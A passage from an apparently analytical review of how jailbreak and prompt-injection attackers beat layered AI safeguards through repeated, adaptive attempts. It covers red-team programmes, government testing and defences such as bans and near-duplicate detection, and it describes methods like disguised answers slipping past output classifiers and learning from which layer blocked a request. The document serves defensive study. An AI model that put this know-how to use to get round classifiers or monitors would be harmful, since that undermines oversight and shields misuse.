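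### When a repeat counts as a new attempt

The compounding formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. Hughes and colleagues checked how much their random changes mattered by also submitting each text request 500 times unchanged. The altered versions succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often, depending on the model. When they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable next token, repeating a request unchanged barely raised the success rate.

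Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *Depth, Not Breadth* that a success rate over $N$ attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, which requires randomness in the attack, the target or its defence. They discovered this through a mistake in their own experiment. One of their attacks always produced the same text, and the target ran at temperature zero, so the 100 recorded attempts were one attempt repeated 100 times. The mistake was not visible in the individual answers. They raised the temperature and ran everything again.

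Their test for the problem takes one line of code. It divides the number of distinct responses for each goal by the number of attempts, then takes the median across goals. A value near 1 means that nearly every attempt produced a different response, and the main repeated experiments scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value suggests the problem but doesn't prove it, because a detector that blocks every attempt with the same refusal also produces identical responses.

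The team then gave each of 100 goals 100 attempts against several defences. The results for the open model Gemma-2-9B show that a per-attempt rate can be misleading. SAGE, a published defence that instructs the guarded model to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts but let at least one succeed on 12 of the 100 goals. LlamaGuard-3, a separate classifier, stopped fewer attempts (95.6%) but failed on only 10 goals.

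Out of 10,000 attempts, SAGE let about 20 succeed, scattered over 12 goals. The classifier let through about 440, concentrated on 10 goals. Retrying therefore helps the attacker much more against SAGE than against the classifier.

SAGE's safety decision is also partly random, because the guarded model produces the assessment and the answer in a single response. Each retry therefore produces a new decision as well as a new answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness by setting the guarded model's temperature to zero. The table shows how many of 100 goals the attacker reached on Gemma.

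| Defence | With randomness | Without randomness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 74 |
| SAGE | 12 | 0 |
| A separate model judges the request (SelfDefend) | 21 | 17 |
| LlamaGuard-3 classifier | 10 | 9 |

SAGE's losses disappeared, while those of the two defences with separate judges hardly changed. The pattern was similar on two other small models, but the results on a 70-billion-parameter model were too uncertain to establish a difference between SAGE and SelfDefend. Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate step that always gives the same verdict on the same text. That removes one way for retries to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee a stronger defence. SAGE lost fewer goals on Gemma than SelfDefend did, even with randomness on.

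A detector without randomness gives the same verdict each time it sees the same text, so an attacker it blocks has to vary the text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker reached 13 goals against LlamaGuard-3 by submitting one disguised version of each request 100 times, and 57 when the wording under the disguise varied as well. Against SAGE, the same two attacks reached 67 and 74 goals, a difference that could be due to chance. The variation also has to affect something the detector responds to. In another comparison, two attacks produced the same number of distinct texts but had very different success against the same classifier, and when the researchers changed the classifier, the attack that had done worse did better.

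The number of attempts an attacker gets can differ between layers of the same stack. If the input classifier is deterministic, resubmitting a text that has already passed it gives the attacker no new attempt at that classifier, but does give a new attempt at the model and the output classifier.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to remove the variation by normalizing characters, capitals and spacing before screening each request, and still counted 100 different texts per goal. They also propose combining SAGE with a classifier, since each stopped a type of attack that the other handled badly, but they did not test the combination. When each defence was used alone, the attack that used both a disguise and varied wording beat it on more than half of the goals.

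### Success by attempt in developers' reports

Developers of commercial models rarely publish success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found such figures only in Anthropic's. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. The available figures are for prompt injection, and most come from tests of a model without the extra safeguards the developer uses in production.

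Three sets of results cover both a single attempt and a larger number of attempts, so they can be used to check the compounding formula. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its February 2026 system card, the document that Anthropic publishes with a new model. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column gives the rate that the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

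| Model and test | One attempt | Larger budget | If every attempt had the single-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |

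In every row the attacker did worse than the formula predicts. This would happen even without learning if some goals were harder than others. Learning would raise the success rate, so we can't tell from these curves how much the attacker learned. Even so, the attacker's success rate for Opus 4.5 grew more than thirteenfold over 100 attempts.

The Opus 4.6 card also reports that added safeguards reduced an attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. This is useful, but far less than the tenfold reduction developers hope each layer will provide. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards, so the setting had a larger effect on the attacker's success than the safeguards did.

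Newer models do much better. According to Schneier, attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 5.5% for Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model, under the same limit. It also reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of all possible scenarios.

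Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 followed, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it largely matched the company's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical interface.

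The 2.0% for Opus 5 is from a test with only 15 attempts, so it is not comparable with the 63% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. The improvement from 5.5% to 2.0% is more informative because the limit on attempts stayed the same. Anthropic also chose the tests and published the results, including those for its competitors' models. None of these figures measure jailbreaks by a malicious user, the main threat that stacks of input and output classifiers are meant to stop.

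### Better attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the attacker can learn between attempts. In each of its 21 scenarios, a model performs a task using material partly written by the attacker. In one, for example, the model decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. The attacker is also a language model, and after each round it receives its earlier attempts, the defending model's responses and feedback from the scoring program. The defender starts each round with no memory of the last, and the contest ends at the attacker's first success or after 15 rounds.

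Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 contests. Jain and colleagues report in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML that attackers succeeded 0 to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3 to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds, depending on the defender. The revised paper gives the 15-round range as 7.9 to 16.8%.

Extra attempts alone, without learning, could account for the final success rates of 7.9% against Claude and 9.5% against GPT-5.4. Attackers failed in all 315 first rounds against each model, but by the rule of three ($3/n$), each result is compatible with a true success rate of almost 1%. If each attempt had a 1% chance, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once $1-0.99^{15}$, or 14%, of the time.

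The timing of the successes is more informative. The table shows new successes, calculated from the cumulative counts Jain and colleagues published for all 945 contests.

| Rounds | New successes | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2–3 | 32 | 16 |
| 4–5 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 6–10 | 37 | 7.4 |
| 11–15 | 23 | 4.6 |

The number of new successes jumped after the first round, by more than chance would plausibly explain. If each contest had a fixed chance of success per round, the expected number would have fallen from one round to the next, because the easiest contests would end first. The attackers' second and third attempts were better than their first. The most obvious explanation is that they learned from the replies, but a language model may also start with a cautious attempt and become bolder regardless of the reply.

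The right control gives two attackers the same number of attempts but lets only one of them see what happened in earlier attempts. Jain and colleagues ran this control on three scenarios, with 36 contests for each kind of attacker and up to 15 attempts per contest. Attackers with access to their history succeeded in 13 contests (36%), and those without it succeeded in none (the upper end of the 95% interval was 9.6%). A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments.

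This experiment was small, but it is the most direct evidence here that adapting helps attackers beyond the effect of having more attempts. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired. Claude had 11 of the successes and GPT-5.4 had two, with 18 contests each, so the benefit of feedback also depends on how well the attacker can use it.

An attacker with no history may also repeat itself, because it doesn't know what it has already tried. Its 15 attempts could then fail the distinct-attempts condition, and part of the gap between the groups would come from avoiding repeats rather than from learning from the defender's replies. A third group that sees its own attempts but not the replies would separate the two effects. Comparing bare refusals, layer attribution and confidence scores would require more groups, all with the same budget.

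The defender's memory also mattered. In another control, with the attackers' instructions unchanged, attackers succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round and in 31% when it remembered earlier rounds. But memory did not help Claude protect a previous user's password. As defender, it failed in all six contests with or without memory.

### Feedback about a stack's layers

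Jain and colleagues tested models without separate detectors, so their control doesn't show how much an attacker learns from a stack. McKenzie and colleagues tested a stack that held attack success to 0% on requests about catastrophic misuse when the attacker did not adapt to it. Success rose to 71% when the attacker could tell which layer had blocked an attempt, and to 33% when the attacker prepared the attack on a substitute system.

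The rise to 71% fits the information calculation, in which layer attribution made each reply far more informative. But it doesn't measure the value of layer attribution, because the adaptive and non-adaptive attacks also differed in method and budget. Measuring that would require testing the same attacker against the same stack with the same number of attempts, once with layer attribution and once with identical refusals. A limit on attempts would do little against the attacker who reached 33%, because that attacker prepared elsewhere.

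Attackers can also succeed when they learn only whether each query was blocked. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) beat leading classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI this way, using about 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively on accounts exempt from bans.

### One success or repeatable access

A goal counts towards the attack success rate at N even if the input that achieved it would fail when sent again. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had worked in Best-of-N sampling, the model gave a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

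Attacks that adapted to their target were more repeatable in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues. They replayed the input sequences from 62 successful contests, unchanged, three times against each of the three models. The sequences worked again on the original target in 67% of trials but on a different model in only 12%. The 67% isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure for repeatability, because a replayed sequence could contain up to 15 inputs and any one of them could succeed.

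Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that lucky results inflate published success rates. They tested four attack methods on open models and had an automated judge assess each success ten times. Requiring all ten verdicts to be "harmful" lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the drop vanished when they removed the randomness from the judge. The experiment therefore shows that the judge was inconsistent about borderline answers, not that the attacks were unreliable. The samples were also small, with only ten prompts in some comparisons, and the models had relatively weak safety training.

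Many borderline answers are of little use to an attacker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues graded successful attacks by severity. Of the 67 goals where attacks got past SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, only 24 produced an answer with operationally useful details. Counting any relevant answer as a success therefore gives a much higher success rate than counting only answers that would help someone cause harm.

Whether an attacker needs more than one success depends on the harm. One success is enough when the damage is immediate and irreversible, as when an agent reveals a password or sends money to the wrong account. It is also enough when one answer contains everything the attacker wanted, because the attacker can save it. For these goals, the attack success rate at N is the right measure, even if the same prompt would fail later.

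Someone working on a long project, such as building a weapon without expertise, needs to get answers repeatedly. If an attack method works on 20% of submissions, the chance of getting ten answers in ten submissions is about 1 in 10 million. An attacker who can retry needs about 50 submissions on average to get ten answers, and 40 of those fail. The method's unreliability therefore protects a system only if the attacker loses something, such as an account, when attempts fail.

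Retrying doesn't help a non-expert who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In prompt injection, the attacker may get only one chance per victim, because a person's agent might process a planted email only once. An injection that works 20% of the time will fail against most people, but an attacker who sends it to 1,000 people can expect about 200 successes.

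## Observation: red-team programmes, government testing and criminal practice

In the experiments so far, researchers decided how many attempts an attacker could make and what the attacker could learn, whereas real attackers decide these things themselves. Red-team programmes, in which a developer invites people to attack its safeguards and often pays for successes, are the closest thing to observing real attackers. They test whole systems against motivated people who may work for days on one idea. But participants differ in skill and effort, the rules change between programmes, and developers and governments publish only part of what they find.

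### A week of public attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by input and output classifiers. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one at a time. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and participants saw whether theirs was detailed enough. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

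Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another participant's method borderline universal, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to pass the last one. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions without a method that Anthropic considered universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

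This is one complete pass per 75,000 chats and one universal jailbreak per 300,000. The average participant spent about 11 hours and had nearly 900 chats. All 339 participants passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who failed it.

If a complete pass had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four falling on the last two days would have been less than 1%. Learning is one explanation, since participants could build on whatever had worked at earlier levels. But eight levels take time to complete even without learning, and the prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 that Anthropic announced on the third day may have led participants to try harder.

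Anthropic says the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader gave quick feedback on the quality of an answer, while someone building a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have retrained them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

In the earlier programme against the prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype may well have been harder to beat, since it refused 44% of ordinary traffic, but the two results don't establish this. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours, which is higher than the public test's rate of one in 3,700.

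### Four designs and 1.7 million queries

The January 2026 successor study, by Cunningham and colleagues, reports red-team programmes against four designs. Participants again had eight questions, this time on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

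The oldest design had an input classifier and a separate output classifier. The next had a single "exchange classifier", which examines the question and answer together. The third added an initial exchange classifier that needed less compute, to select which conversations the main one would check. The final production system used a probe for that first step. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from the published counts, assuming finds are independent.

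| Design | Queries | High-risk finds | Queries per find | 95% range | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 31,000 to 100,000 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 31,000 to 930,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 49,000 to 350,000 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 36,000 to 7.8 million | 0 |

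The change from the first design to the second suggests that a defence with more layers is not always stronger. Participants had beaten the first design by getting the model to disguise its answers, sometimes so that they made sense only alongside the question. The output classifier never received the question, so it could not recognize such an answer as harmful. The second design replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that examined both texts. Its rate of high-risk finds was about half that of the first design, although it cost 50% more to run.

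These attacks also made the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive worse answers than an ordinary user. The gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

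Against the oldest design, four attacks got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest find took longer on the final system than on any other. That comparison favours a system with few finds, because the quickest of 13 finds will usually be faster than a single find, even if the systems are equally hard to beat.

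In half a million queries, no participant in the paid programme got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions. But according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What one find in 53,000 queries means

A rate of one high-risk find per 53,000 queries is very low for each attempt, but high enough to make a find likely over a whole programme. If every query had that chance of success, a single attacker would have even odds of a find after about 37,000 queries. Over 198,000 queries, the size of the programme against the final system, the chance of at least one find would be 97.5%.

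The calculation wrongly treats queries as independent draws. Most queries in a red-team programme build on earlier ones. A participant tries an idea, examines the refusal, changes part of the prompt and tries again. A successful query may depend on hundreds of earlier failures, so it can't be assigned a chance of success separately from them.

Participants also differ greatly. Those who attacked the final system made about 114 queries an hour on average. At that pace, the person who found the vulnerability in 30 hours would have made about 3,400 queries, and the other participants together would have made nearly 195,000 without a high-risk find. The published rate of one in 198,000 therefore doesn't describe the successful participant or the others. Someone as skilled as the successful participant might need a few thousand queries, while many others might never succeed.

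The rate per query measures how hard it is to discover an attack. Once attackers have a universal jailbreak, they can, like Lohn's attacker, keep what has worked and use it on new questions with a high chance of success until the developer fixes the weakness.

The 13 finds may not be independent either. Several could be versions of one idea, and a participant who has beaten the system once will find the next attack easier. If the finds are not independent, the ranges in the table are too narrow.

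In the denominator, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for something else. This choice is sensible, but it could also exclude a careful attacker who rarely triggered a refusal.

Even if the finds were independent, the evidence that the final system is harder to beat than the oldest design would be weak. If the two were equally easy to beat, the final system would still have had at most one of their 14 combined finds about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group. Together they had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If all four designs were equally easy to beat, a split this favourable to the newer ones would occur a little less than 5% of the time.

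The programmes also had different rules. For the last two designs, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. The extra information and money should have helped attackers, but the team also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting some of the partial successes that count as high-risk finds. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the switch to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends largely on the classifiers.

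### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

Gray Swan, the firm behind the prompt-injection benchmarks in developers' reports, also runs public competitions. In a 2025 competition held with the UK AI Security Institute, participants tried to make 22 AI agents break rules by leaking data or carrying out forbidden transactions. The organizers counted about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

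That is roughly one success per 30 attempts, compared with one per 53,000 in Anthropic's programme. The difference is weak evidence of which defences were stronger, because the competition counted a single broken rule as a success, while Anthropic's participants needed one attack that worked on most of eight questions. Attackers in the competition could also hide instructions in material that an agent had to process to do its job.

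The competition is more useful for comparing models under the same rules. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared attack success in this competition with the models' scores on GPQA, a measure of general capability, and found almost no relationship ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute attributes robustness mainly to how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

Competitions also supply attacks for later tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the attack set was fixed, these figures don't show how Astra would have done as a target in the competition.

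### How long government experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023, many in partnership with their developers. Its red team poses as an attacker, searches for universal jailbreaks and reports them to the developer. UK AISI says it has found one in every system tested, and that the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

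The institute's best-known measurement compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse and more than seven hours to get the second to do so, which the institute describes as a 40-fold increase in effort. It says the broader progress followed additional safeguards such as safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

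The 40-fold increase comes from comparing two different kinds of work. The expert beat the first model with an attack that was already public but had to invent a new one for the second. Blocking one well-known attack could therefore have produced much of the increase, even if the second model was no better against new ones. With only two models, the comparison also can't show how much each added layer contributed.

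*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, gives figures that vary almost as much within a single generation of models. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The strength of the stack an attacker faces can thus depend on the topic of the request and the company whose model they use.

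Time is, as Davies says, a "pretty rough metric", because it depends on who does the work and which attacks they already know. An expert who has spent two years breaking these systems may succeed in an afternoon where a newcomer would need months. Automation also complicates the measure, because a program can make thousands of attempts while the expert does something else.

The institute's testers may also have better access than an outside attacker. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards during testing so they could examine the others separately. This is close to full knowledge of the design, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need more hours than the testers did.

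The red team's record of universal success continued in 2026. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Its reporter also watched four experts ask an unnamed chatbot for instructions for making a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually answered.

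Six hours is slightly less than the seven an expert needed for the stronger model in the earlier comparison, but this doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the earlier figure is for biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily. The six-hour figure is for hacking, where a strict classifier would block many honest users because legitimate security work resembles misuse.

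According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. Penligent adds that OpenAI blocked the specific jailbreaks and that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI has since strengthened the model's own refusals. In a post on the path to Astra, it reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's collection of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both figures come from OpenAI's own set of tests, they don't show how long an expert would now need to get past these refusals.

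Human hours may become a worse measure as automated attacks improve. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI announced in February 2026, needed nearly as many queries against Anthropic's classifiers as all participants combined made in the programme that tested the oldest design. The main obstacle for an attacker with such a tool is making that many queries without losing access.

### Every system broke, and the best ones became harder to break

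Testers have found a way through every system UK AISI has examined, but getting through the best ones now takes an expert hours or days instead of minutes. These results support both the view that layered safeguards fail and the view that they work, though people often present the two as rivals.

The unbroken record of successes is good evidence against any claim that a stack is secure, but poor evidence of whether defences are improving. A team with enough time and access might break every system in 2024 and every system in 2026, even if the later ones were a hundred times harder to break. The record also doesn't distinguish a system that fell in 10 minutes from one that fell in 10 weeks.

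Attacker effort is the better measure of progress, but the evidence for a rise as large as 40-fold is narrow, coming mainly from biological misuse and from developers who invested heavily in defending against it. UK AISI says that some recent systems still fall to simple, widely available jailbreaks. It has also seen much less progress on open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers with the detectors switched off.

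How much protection the extra effort provides depends on the attacker. A stack that takes 30 hours to beat can stop most casual misuse, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But 30 hours of skilled work is a small expense for a well-funded group that plans to spend months on a weapon. Anthropic's maximum reward of $35,000 is a rough guide to what such work costs when it is legal.

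Casual attackers can copy a published jailbreak, so how long it keeps working after its discovery matters as much as how long it took to find. The query rates and expert hours do not measure how long jailbreaks last.

These observations also don't show that layers multiply an attacker's work as the independence calculation predicts, because developers changed their training data, classifiers and models at the same time as they added layers. In the one case where Anthropic replaced two separate classifiers with a single better-informed one, high-risk findings became rarer.

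### How criminals test malware

Malware authors faced a similar problem long before language models existed. A malicious program meant for many victims has to get past many antivirus products, and each one that detects it reduces the number of computers it can infect. Authors therefore test a program against these products before releasing it, change the parts that trigger detection, and test it again.

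Legitimate scanning services run a file through dozens of antivirus products and share suspicious files with the antivirus companies, so an author who tests new malware there may help those companies detect it. Criminals responded by setting up scanning services that did not share the files.

Scan4You was one of the largest services for testing malware against antivirus products. It operated from 2009 to 2016, and in 2018 a federal jury in Virginia convicted Ruslans Bondars, who had helped to run it. He received a 14-year prison sentence. According to the US Department of Justice, the service promised customers not to pass information about their files to the antivirus industry. One customer tested malware there that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from American shops.

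Similar services continued to operate after the conviction. In May 2025, American authorities working with Dutch and Finnish police seized the domain of one, AVCheck, along with sites that sold "crypting", which disguises malware so that antivirus products don't recognize it. Customers could use a crypting service to change a program and AVCheck to find out whether the change had worked.

These cases confirm that attackers will pay for feedback, and that they especially value feedback the defender doesn't know about. A scanning report that lists each product's verdict is similar to layer attribution, because the malware's author can see which detectors still catch it. The failed attempts happen elsewhere, before the malware reaches a victim.

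The comparison with AI detection stacks is imperfect. A typical victim runs one antivirus product, so the malware has to pass many detectors across its victims instead of several in a row on one computer. The court cases also don't show how many attempts a malware author typically needed.

A more important difference favours AI developers. Anyone can buy an antivirus product and test files against it in private, but Anthropic and OpenAI run their classifiers on their own computers. Attackers can still practise on a substitute, as in the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, but they can get feedback from the real classifiers only by sending their attempts to the company they are trying to evade.

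## Defences that watch the series of attempts or withhold feedback

An attacker who practises on a company's own classifiers leaves the company a record of blocked attempts. Each attempt may look ambiguous, but a hundred variations on one refused request in an afternoon rarely come from an honest user. The company can therefore judge the series as well as each attempt, then close the account, limit further attempts or repair the detectors. It can also reveal less about each block so that the attacker learns less from it.

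### A chance of being caught on each attempt

Lohn adds detection to the model of an attacker who keeps what works. Each blocked attempt now has a probability $d$ of exposing the attacker. Beating $n$ layers takes $n(1-p)/p$ blocked attempts on average, and Lohn gives the chance that the attacker gets through all of them unnoticed as

$$P = (1-d)^{n(1-p)/p}$$

In the four-layer example, where each layer misses 10% of attempts, the exponent is 36. If $d$ is 5%, the formula implies that about 16% of campaigns go undetected. Without detection, every attacker who kept trying would get through.

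With $N_A$ attackers, the chance of at least one breach is $1-(1-P)^{N_A}$. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to beat, and each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. The formula puts the chance of any breach below 5%. When $p$ and $d$ are small, Lohn's condition for a workable defence is

$$\frac{nd}{p} - \ln N_A > 1$$

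In the example, the left side is $15 - 11.5 = 3.5$. The number of attackers enters only through its logarithm, so when $d$ equals $p$, two or three extra layers are enough to offset a tenfold increase in attackers.

These figures are too optimistic, because the formula gives every attacker the average number of blocked attempts. Some attackers are lucky and need far fewer, and they are the most likely to escape notice. The chance of beating one layer before being caught is $p/(p+d(1-p))$, so the correct result under the same assumptions is

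$$P = \left(\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}\right)^{n}$$

For the four-layer example this gives 23% instead of 16%. The 15-layer example changes much more. Its $p$ and $d$ are equal, so an attacker has roughly even odds of getting past each layer before being caught, and about 1 attacker in 22,000 gets past all 15. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%. Reducing that chance below 5% would take 22 layers. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since each added layer roughly halves the number of attackers who get through.

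The table applies both formulas to the four-layer example. The last column is for an attacker who can't learn from blocks and has to pass all four layers in one attempt.

| Chance of being caught per blocked attempt | Undetected, Lohn's formula | Undetected, allowing for luck | Undetected, attacker who can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 71% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 16% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 1.6% | 0.05% |

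Detection and secrecy therefore strengthen each other. An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked an attempt needs more attempts to find a way through, and each extra attempt is another chance to be caught.

Lohn assumes that detection removes the attacker and that the defender then uses the logs to repair every layer the attacker had beaten. The repair is essential because if the defender only closes the account, the attacker opens another and continues from the same point. With 36 blocked attempts and a 5% chance of detection on each, the attacker would need an average of 1.8 replacement accounts.

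Even with repairs, an attacker can start again from the beginning, and running three campaigns instead of one raises the chance of success from 23% to 54%. Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn. The model also leaves out the possibility that repairs prompted by one attacker will stop others, which would help the defender.

### Account bans and rate limits

A provider can count each account's blocked requests and suspend the account when the count reaches a limit. It can also cap requests per minute or per day.

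A cap on all requests has to be high enough for business customers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) noted that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, the 660,000 queries that Davies and colleagues used against Anthropic's classifiers would take about six hours.

A cap on blocked requests is more promising, because honest users are rarely blocked. With a limit of ten blocked requests a day per account, the learning attacker in the four-layer example would need four days on one account, while the attacker who can't learn would need nearly two years for an even chance of success. With 690 accounts, however, the attacker who can't learn would need only a day.

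How well bans and caps work therefore depends on how much a new account costs. Chen and colleagues assumed that a provider could require something with a practical cost, such as a valid credit card or phone number. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) replied in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that fake accounts cost attackers very little. Stronger identity checks would raise the price, but they would also shut out people without the right documents and end anonymous use. Attackers can also steal accounts from real customers. A stolen account has a history of legitimate use, and banning it punishes the victim.

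Bans also catch honest users. Suppose a stack wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, and the provider suspends anyone with three blocks in a day. Even if false alarms were random, someone who makes 100 harmless requests a day would have about a 5% chance of suspension within a year, and a service with a million such users would suspend around 50,000 of them. False alarms also cluster, because some users keep asking about sensitive subjects, as a toxicology student does about poisons. The student may have more blocks than a careful attacker, so a count alone is a poor reason for a permanent ban. A temporary limit followed by human review would do less harm, but it would cost more and give the attacker more time.

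The case for bans rests mostly on hypothetical calculations. Davies and colleagues did not face bans, so their attack didn't test enforcement. If they had been banned once per 1,000 queries, they would have lost 660 accounts, an obstacle for an amateur but perhaps not for a criminal group.

### Detecting near-copies of earlier queries

An attacker searching for a weakness usually sends many small variations of one input. Chen and colleagues proposed using the similarity between these inputs to detect the search before it succeeds. They worked on image classifiers, where an attacker makes slight changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it.

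Their system converts each image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. It calculates the average distance between a new image and the 50 most similar earlier images from the same account. If this average is below a threshold, the system closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the images in an ordinary collection would fall below it.

Two standard attacks succeeded every time if the attacker could keep opening accounts, but they triggered averages of 288 and 6,377 detections. The most effective attack designed to evade the system succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. If the provider kept each query for 100 hours, an attacker using this method could avoid detection by waiting for old queries to expire, but producing a single altered image would then take more than a year.

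The number of accounts an attacker needed depended mainly on the length of the attack. The system compares each query with 50 earlier ones, so the standard attacks lost an account about every 51 queries and seemed to need about a hundred accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues tested the same system with attacks that needed fewer queries. These attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time using an average of 2 to 21 accounts, though some had the easier goal of causing any wrong label instead of a chosen one.

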